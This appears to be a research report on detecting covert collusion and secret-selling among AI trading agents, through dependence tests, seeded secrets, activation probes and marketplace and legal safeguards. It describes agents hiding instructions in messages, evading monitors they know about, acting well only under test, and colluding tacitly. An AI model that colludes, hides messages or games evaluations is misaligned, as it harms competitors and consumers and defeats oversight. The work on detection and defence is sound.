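An overseer who only reads transcripts can miss hidden messages. But a stolen bid is worth little to a rival that doesn't act on it, so the overseer can look for a connection between the bid and the rival's behaviour.

Let X be the seller's private information, Y the buyer's action, and Z everything the buyer could have learned through authorised channels, including public information. The overseer wants to know whether Y still varies with X when Z stays the same. The standard measure of this is conditional mutual information:

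I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) × p(y | z) ) ]

The sum covers every combination of secret, action and authorised information. The result is zero if learning the secret wouldn't help someone who already knows Z predict the action. Otherwise, it measures in bits how much the secret would help.

Suppose two rival companies each bid high or low every week. The first is equally likely to do either, and the second has no legitimate way to predict which. The measure is zero if their bids match half the time and 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, if they match 90% of the time.

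Small samples can make unrelated choices look connected. Two independent coins, each tossed once a week for twenty weeks, would appear to share about 0.04 bits on average. To allow for this, the overseer can shuffle the records, pairing each of the company's bids with the rival's bid from another week in which the authorised information was the same. If the real records show a much stronger connection than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector that combines tests like these with the timing of messages and patterns in tool calls. The detector needs no access to the agents' models, but Ghanem had not yet measured how well it works.

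The main difficulty is that two agents can behave alike without exchanging anything. Suppose both companies' agents subscribe to the same market report, which predicts strong demand half the time, and both bid high when it does and low otherwise, so their bids always match. An overseer who leaves the report out of Z will measure a full bit of dependence between the bids and suspect two honest agents. If the overseer includes the report in Z, the measured dependence falls to zero.

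Shared training is harder to account for. If the "secret" is a plan that one agent thought up, another copy of the same model might think of it independently. The overseer can't list everything the model learned in training and include it in Z, but it can put an uninvolved copy of the model in the buyer's position, with the same public information, and see whether that copy acts the same way.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a version of this idea in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, one seller's messages contained hidden instructions telling a partner whether to keep or lower its price. Denamganaï replayed the partner's recorded prompts with those messages reworded but their ordinary meaning unchanged. He then did the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model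 without the partner's private instructions and notes. If only the partner changed its price, it was probably responding to something hidden in the wording.

Each score below is roughly the share of the partner's pricing choices that changed minus the share of the outsider's that changed. For comparison, an AI monitor read every seller's messages in the ten markets of each kind to look for collusion.

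| Type of market | Partner's score minus outsider's | Markets the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement between the sellers | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a bonus but send neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a bonus and one states its plans openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden instructions and openly stated plans | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

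The replay test clearly separated the markets with hidden instructions from the others. The monitor flagged more of the supposedly innocent markets than of those with only hidden instructions. These flags weren't obviously wrong, because sellers in the innocent markets had openly discussed minimum prices, which a competition regulator might also object to. When the monitor read only the messages of the seller giving the instructions, it never reported collusion.

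Denamganaï wrote the hidden instructions and told the partner how to read them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such a system. It also used only one model. The test can't detect sellers who collude only because they share a bonus, or a secret sold in plain words, which the outsider would understand as well as the partner. If copies of a model learned the same hidden convention in training, the outsider would respond to it too, so the gap would shrink and the test could miss the collusion. Shared training can also make honest agents appear to collude in a simple dependence test.

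### Planting a secret to see where it goes

An overseer can avoid both confounders by drawing the secret at random, because neither a market report nor shared training can help an agent guess the result of a fair draw.

Suppose a marketplace runs test auctions in which one of 16 delivery slots carries a small bonus. Before each auction it draws the slot at random and tells only Agent A, so the slot serves as a seeded secret. Agent B, which has no authorised way to learn the slot, would pick it by chance once in 16 auctions. It would pick it three times in a row with probability

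(1/16)³ = 1/4,096.

A cautious buyer might use what it learned only half the time and choose at random otherwise. Over ten auctions, it would still have about a 70% chance of picking the right slot at least five times. An agent that was only guessing would do that in about one of every 5,400 sets of ten auctions.

The overseer has to be more careful when watching many agents. Among 100 agents there are 9,900 possible seller-buyer pairs, counting each agent in either role. If the overseer tested each pair with three auctions, it should expect two or three perfect matches by chance. With five auctions per pair, it should expect about 0.01 such matches.

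Even a convincing match doesn't prove a sale. Agent A may have given the secret away, or leaked it by accident, as models did in the earlier experiments with PINs and web browsing. Someone may have broken into the marketplace's records. A payment from Agent B to Agent A soon after each auction would make a sale much more likely.

A lack of matches doesn't prove innocence either. The bonus may be too small to be worth buying, or Agent A may recognize the auction as a test and avoid colluding. Seeded secrets work best if they look like the information agents normally handle.

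If ten agents know the same secret, a match shows that it got out but not who passed it on. Traitor tracing solves this by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. For example, a company could add a different invented customer to each agent's copy of its customer list. In a longer document, it could vary the wording. If the document has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, the company can make more than a million distinct copies.

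A recipient that summarizes the document may remove these marks, and several recipients that pool their copies can make the marks harder to trace. Designers can choose marks that still identify at least one member of such a group, but those marks have to be longer. A short fact such as a bid price has almost no room for a mark, because changing the price would mislead the agents that legitimately need it.

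The marketplace could get around this in its test auctions by putting a bonus on ten slots and telling each of ten agents about a different one. The buyer's choice would then point to the agent that had informed it. But a buyer choosing at random would pick one of those ten slots 62.5% of the time, so a single choice would often incriminate an honest agent. Repeating the test makes this less likely. With new draws each time, the chance that a random buyer would pick the same agent's slot in three auctions in a row is 10/4,096, or about 1 in 410.

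### How well do collusion detectors work?

Planting secrets takes preparation, so an overseer would also want a detector that works on ordinary activity. Some detectors analyze what agents write, and others measure what agents do, as Nakamura and colleagues did using regret as the metric. A detector can also use a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing text. One such detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in those numbers.

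Researchers often summarize a detector's accuracy as its AUROC. This is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of collusion than to a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to steer the vote, then tested them on a card game in which two players secretly signalled to each other. For each of four open models, the best way of combining the agents' probe scores had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

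These figures slightly overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers compared several ways of combining scores and had only 40 games. The probes also worked less well when agents colluded without instructions. But reading transcripts can be almost useless in such cases. In one set of 229 such episodes, the agents put their coordination into words in only two.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 simulated code reviews. They found a more serious problem with earlier tests, which could mislead in three ways.

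Scoring a discussion after the vote can overstate how well an overseer would detect collusion beforehand, because the result itself indicates whether agents colluded. A simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' preferred option had an AUROC of 0.99, but it could detect nothing before the vote. The AUROC of two AI judges that read the discussions fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

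Another test compares agents instructed to collude with agents given no such instructions. A probe can do well on this test by detecting the instructions, even if it can't detect whether the agent decided to collude. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions and refused. A probe built by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish these agents from real colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The best new probe seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text it processed.

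The third pitfall is to conclude from the probes' better performance that text monitors are bad at reading. In 57% of the attempts to collude on committees, no colluder argued publicly for the preferred option before the vote, so a text monitor had little to find. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1% on innocent discussions.

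Probes can detect more than the instructions in an agent's prompt. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that left them free to collude or refuse, then trained a probe to tell which they had chosen. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 even after the researchers removed the instructions. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The best of their earlier probes almost always scored these agents higher than honest ones, but at its usual threshold it also flagged more than a fifth of the innocent groups.

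Whether a probe could detect an agent selling secrets depends largely on why the agent is selling. A probe might detect an instruction to sell from the agent's operator or a hacker, but if the agent decided to sell by itself, the probe would have to detect that decision, and probes for decisions are still fairly weak. The overseer also needs access to the model's activations, which it won't normally have for another company's agent. All these tests involved agents steering votes or signalling in a game, so nobody yet knows how well the detectors would find an agent selling a secret.

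### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose 1% of the exchanges on a platform are covert. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 exchanges, 100 are covert and 9,900 are legitimate, so the detector raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

If only 0.1% of exchanges were covert, less than 2% of flagged exchanges would actually be covert, so a platform that automatically banned every flagged agent would mostly ban honest ones.

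Mohsin and Rahman's results from committee discussions are a more realistic guide to what a platform might expect. The table shows how often each detector caught an attempt before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column applies those rates to a platform where 1% of exchanges are covert.

| Detector | Attempts caught | Share of alerts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that knows every public position | 5% | 5% |
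| Probe built by Rose and colleagues' method | 6% | 6% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% | 17% |
| Better of the two AI judges | 25% | 20% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 31% |
| Best probe, which mostly recognizes instructions | 86% | 46% |

Even these figures may be optimistic. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the best probe between code reviews and committees, in either direction, a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate gave 2.5% to 4%. At 4%, only about 18% of the probe's alerts would be correct, even if it still caught 86% of attempts. In a related test, telling agents about the monitor and telling the colluders to evade it cut the share of attempts caught from 87% to 55%.

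A weak detector can still help an overseer decide where to look. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how competition authorities screen large numbers of bids for suspicious patterns, then audit the companies that stand out. A platform could likewise use its detector to choose which pairs of agents to test with seeded secrets.

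Suppose the detector, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, flags an exchange that then has a 15% chance of being covert. The platform runs three test auctions, and the suspected buyer picks the right slot every time. Even if a real buyer would do that only one time in ten, the result is about 410 times more likely from a real buyer than from a guesser. This raises the chance that the exchange was covert from 15% to nearly 99%, provided the platform can rule out an innocent leak. Running the original detector again would add much less, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

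The platform would still have to decide whom to hold responsible. Idowu and colleagues point out that operators can copy or modify agents at almost no cost, and that collusion can be very hard to trace to a particular part of a model or its training. The agent that picked the slots may no longer exist by the time an auditor investigates, so the platform needs to know which company was running it.

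## How can confidential exchange be allowed without hiding collusion?

A marketplace can keep its traders' information confidential and still check for collusion, mainly by restricting what leaves a sealed session and keeping a random sample of transcripts that only an auditor can open. This should do honest sellers little harm if the transcripts rarely leak. But hiding data from rivals doesn't make an exchange legal. The US government sued RealPage, a software company, for using landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. The law is much less clear about agents that keep prices high without being told to and without communicating.

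### What a sealed session hides

Bottazzi and Park note that the principals in an NDAI session see only the final agreement, if there is one. This protects an inventor if the buyer declines the deal, but it would equally protect two manufacturers whose agents had used the session to discuss next month's prices, because an auditor would later find no record of the discussion.

But the manufacturers can't use the discussion if both agents forget it, so some information has to leave the machine. The agents could agree on a sham sale of a worthless invention and encode next month's price in the fee. Or the manufacturers could run a program that takes in both sets of private figures and outputs the price each should charge.

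An auditor can therefore learn a lot by checking what leaves a session. Suppose the fee can be any whole number of dollars from $320,000 to $800,000, the range for the solvent method. That allows about 480,000 different fees, enough for the cartel to convey any price up to $4,800 to the nearest cent. If the marketplace rounds fees to the nearest $10,000, only 49 are possible, and the cartel needs four sessions to convey the same price. The rounding costs an honest trader at most $5,000.

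### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it costs an honest trader |
|---|---|---|
| Approved programs with public code | Programs that pool rivals' prices or release forbidden data | A wait for approval, and trouble fitting unusual deals |
| Limits on what leaves the session | Messages hidden in fees or contracts | Less precise prices and simpler contracts |
| Transcripts that only an auditor can open | Anything the agents discussed openly | A risk that the secret leaks |
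| Random audits | Misconduct that happens repeatedly | Some delay, and a smaller risk of a leak |
| Identified agents | Suspiciously frequent partners, and cheats who return under new names | The marketplace learns who is trading secrets |
| Payments through recorded accounts | Payments with no matching purchase | Whoever keeps the accounts learns what each deal was worth |

Attestation lets an auditor check that a machine is running an approved program, but a language model inside that program can still talk about anything. The code that controls what the machine remembers and releases should be public, but the buyer's instructions to its agent should stay private so that sellers can't practise fooling the agent.

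Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change, so that they can't form the lasting partnerships that collusion needs. But an auditor needs permanent identities to detect such partnerships. A marketplace could meet both needs by hiding agents' identities from each other while recording which company runs each one. Honest traders would then lose the benefit of a good reputation, unless the marketplace vouched for their records.

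Colluders could also rent a sealed machine elsewhere. Reid and colleagues find that controls on agents become harder for a company to apply as its agents deal with more outsiders. But a company can at least forbid its own agents to use unapproved machines. Once honest traders have an approved machine to use, an agent that uses a different one looks more suspicious.

### What does it cost to keep a transcript?

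The sealed machine could encrypt each transcript so that only an auditor can read it. Two organisations could each hold part of the key so that neither could open a transcript alone, but the seller would still worry about leaks.

As an illustration, suppose a transcript leaks before payment with probability q, and the seller then gets nothing. The seller's share of the secret's value is 0.7, and it could earn 0.4 of the value without selling. It will still trade if

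(1 − q) × 0.7 > 0.4, which means q < 0.43, approximately.

For the solvent method, a 10% chance of a leak would lower the seller's expected income from $560,000 to $504,000, still well above the $320,000 it could earn alone. If the two sides split the gains evenly, as in the NDAI model, and α is the share the owner can earn alone, the general limit is

q < (1 − α)/(1 + α).

An owner who could earn 80% of the value alone would stop trading once q reached about 0.11. The calculation also assumes that a sale is certain unless the transcript leaks. If the agents have only a 50% chance of agreeing, and a leak ruins the seller either way, the limit on q for the solvent method falls from 0.43 to about 0.27. Leaks after payment mostly hurt the buyer, so the buyer would offer less.

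Keeping only a random sample of transcripts reduces these drawbacks and works well against cartels, because they usually have to meet repeatedly. Suppose the machine keeps 5% of transcripts, chosen after each session ends. A cartel that meets monthly has a 46% chance of having at least one transcript kept in a year. If auditors recognize collusion in half of the transcripts they read, they have about a 26% chance of catching the cartel that year.

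An inventor who uses the machine once has a 5% chance of leaving a transcript. Even if one in ten transcripts leaked before payment, the expected loss on the solvent method would be only $2,800. But the penalty for collusion would have to be large enough to deter a cartel that expects to escape detection in most years.

### When is sharing information illegal?

Exchanging sensitive information can break competition law even if rivals never agree on a particular price. They also don't have to exchange it directly.

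The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's case against RealPage, the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. RealPage collected confidential data from landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. Each landlord had its own agreement with RealPage. The government alleged that these agreements unlawfully shared sensitive information and aligned landlords' pricing, and that RealPage had monopolized the market for such software.

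The software's rules allegedly favoured high rents. Its recommendations could rise above a ceiling based on competitors' data but couldn't fall below a similar floor. Competing landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage hosted.

RealPage settled in November 2025. The main terms are:

- The software can't use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions.
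- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on this data can't distinguish areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to rises and falls.
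- A monitor will check compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense, and the government can inspect the code.
- The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

The 12-month delay makes it harder for a cartel to use the data to catch cheats. In the earlier example of two manufacturers, the agreement held if δ was at least 0.5. If noticing a cheat takes k months instead of one, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5, so with a 12-month delay δ has to be at least 0.94. That would stop an agent from colluding if it expects its operator to replace it soon. But an established company's monthly δ is usually above 0.99, so the delay alone might not stop a patient landlord, and the other restrictions matter too.

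A federal judge has approved the settlement, under which RealPage admits no wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on 18 May. A court has also approved the settlement of renters' class actions against RealPage and many large landlords, which Strupp (2026) describes in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement made their claims moot. In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

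EU law is similarly broad. It prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so rivals can break it by coordinating informally. Idowu and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2025 fines of €329 million against the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which had exchanged sensitive information, divided up markets and agreed not to poach each other's staff. Even public statements can cause concern. In 2016 the Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans to raise prices, though it didn't fine them. Intermediaries can be liable too, as AC-Treuhand was.

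The government objected to RealPage's use of rivals' data in pricing, whether or not one landlord could read another's leases, so sealed hardware wouldn't excuse a program that worked the same way. A marketplace could reasonably allow sealed sales of inventions while banning sealed exchanges of current prices between competitors. Selling information isn't suspicious in itself. In a later filing, the US Department of Justice noted that a paid subscription doesn't by itself make information nonpublic or competitively sensitive.

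### What if nobody told the agents to collude?

If two companies' agents email each other and agree to raise prices, the emails are evidence of an agreement. It is less clear what happens if a company had forbidden its agent to do this. UNCITRAL's model law would usually treat an agent's actions as its user's, but that rule covers contracts, and competition authorities may disagree.

Tacit collusion, where sellers coordinate without communicating, is harder to prosecute than explicit collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) explains that the law largely tolerates it, partly because people find it difficult to sustain. The paper argues that AI agents may find it easier to sustain and may leave no evidence of intent.

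Its experiments used pairs of agents running on a small DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. The competitive and monopoly prices were again $1.47 and $1.92. The last column shows how far the agents' profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

| What the researchers did | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agents to maximize profit | $1.67 | 44% |
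| Also said that their behaviour would be monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Told them to maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Had another agent impose fines | $1.64 | 39% |
| Adjusted the model's internal calculations | $1.49 | 1% |

With only 20 runs of each kind, the effects of monitoring and fines could easily be due to chance. Telling agents to avoid collusion raised their prices but lowered their profits, so they may just have been pricing badly. A court that read the instruction would probably still conclude that the companies wanted to compete.

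The agents' written reasoning was no more helpful as evidence. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make its behavior range from competitive to highly collusive, but the AI model judging its reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% across the whole range. Six other judges didn't reliably detect the change either.

These results come from one small model in a simple game. GPT-5.4 was better at following instructions to avoid collusion, which weakens the paper's argument that the law should assume reasoning agents will collude. But intent is still hard to prove. California has responded with a law that, according to the paper, helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

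### Can leniency persuade an agent to confess?

Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues consider how such tools might work on AI agents. They cite the EU's case against truck manufacturers, in which MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by confessing first.

Suppose a manufacturer expects its cartel to earn it an extra 50 in future, and would pay a fine of 200 if someone else exposed the cartel first. If the chance of that is r, staying silent is worth

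(1 − r) × 50 − r × 200.

This is negative if r is above 0.2, so the company should confess if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a partner will confess first or investigators will find out. Now suppose an agent runs the cartel and cares about its trading profits, but its operator pays any fines. The second term then disappears for the agent, so it always does better by staying silent.

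Leniency works best on the company because it has money and a reputation to lose. The company can then instruct its agent to report any offer to collude, or make avoiding fines one of the agent's goals. An agent trading secretly for its own ends is harder to influence. It might respond to an offer of continued operation or more computing time, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Some agents also couldn't confess because they wouldn't know they were colluding. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that avoids this problem. The first seller to cut its price gets a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Each seller then has a reason to cut first, and in theory the guarantee never has to pay, though someone still has to decide which price cuts qualify.

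An overseer that pays for confessions is buying information, so the disclosure paradox applies here too. Once the agent has shown its evidence, it has to trust the overseer to pay. Agents might also invent accusations against competitors, though seeded secrets could help expose these. Or agents might collude and take turns reporting each other. An operator that ran both agents would profit whenever the reward exceeded the penalty. If the only penalty is to shut down an agent that the operator can restart for nothing, any reward would make this scheme profitable.

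### Do fines and market rules work better?

Fines can deter collusion by programs that learn from them. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated collusion between simple learning programs. The fines in the DeepSeek experiment had little effect, perhaps because they took only a few percent of profits and the model had already finished training. Like leniency, penalties should apply to the company rather than the agent, because a banned agent is easy to replace.

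Changing the market may be more reliable, since it doesn't require anyone to prove misconduct. Authorities can use sealed bids, delay the release of sales figures or help new competitors enter. Keppo and colleagues found that the number of sellers mattered a great deal in their pricing experiment:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
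| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents running on models of different sizes | 21% |

Adding a third seller raised prices, so adding competitors doesn't always help immediately. Mixing different kinds of programs worked well, but mixing larger and smaller language models didn't, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

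### Should agents need a certificate to set prices?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes that agents pass a test before making decisions that affect markets. Examiners would put an agent in simulated markets with various competitors, including known colluders, and measure its prices and profits. To pass and receive a certificate, the agent would have to set sensible prices near the competitive level. The tests would stay private and change often, and a company that retrained the agent or altered its instructions would lose the certificate.

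The paper answers four main objections:

- **Simulations may exaggerate the danger.** Real markets have more sellers and less predictable demand. The paper replies that they also have stable competitors and regular seasons, which can help colluders.
- **People may lawfully match each other's prices.** The paper replies that the law tolerates this because it is hard for people to keep up, and agents may not have that difficulty.
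- **Existing law can adapt.** The paper replies that courts still look for evidence of an agreement, and that high prices alone don't prove one.
- **Better technology or competition between AI suppliers will solve the problem.** The paper replies that companies have little reason to reject an agent that raises their profits.

The first objection is probably the strongest. Examiners can calculate the competitive price in a simulation because they wrote the rules for demand, but nobody knows it exactly in a real market. Testing each agent in several simulated industries would help, but small companies might struggle to afford it.

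An agent might also recognize the test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during inspections. The paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal calculations. An agent that passed a pricing test might still sell its company's bid, so examiners would need to test for covert trade separately.

### What is ARIA building?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools to help agents make secure deals. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a programme with three parts: open-source tools, basic research, and an Arena where agents compete at tasks while other agents try to make them break their security rules. Agents score points for completing their tasks and for keeping information safe. One goal is verifiable forgetting, so that someone could show their financial history to a lender and know that it was gone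 after the decision.

ARIA recognizes that agents with cryptographic skills might "collude and cartelise against humans". It plans a tool that would turn the record of an agent's dealings into a short report that the agent's user can verify, and an auditor that checks whether software follows the agreed protocol. These could help an overseer inspect a confidential deal without reading all of it, but ARIA expects to focus mostly on tools for negotiating and designing secure protocols.

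Much of this work has only just begun. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a new research centre with a £2.4 million grant from the ARIA programme. The centre will study how a supplier's agent could prove, for example, that a product was made by a particular process without revealing commercial secrets. ARIA also funded Bottazzi and Park's disclosure experiment.

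ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but doesn't appear to have published any results from it yet.
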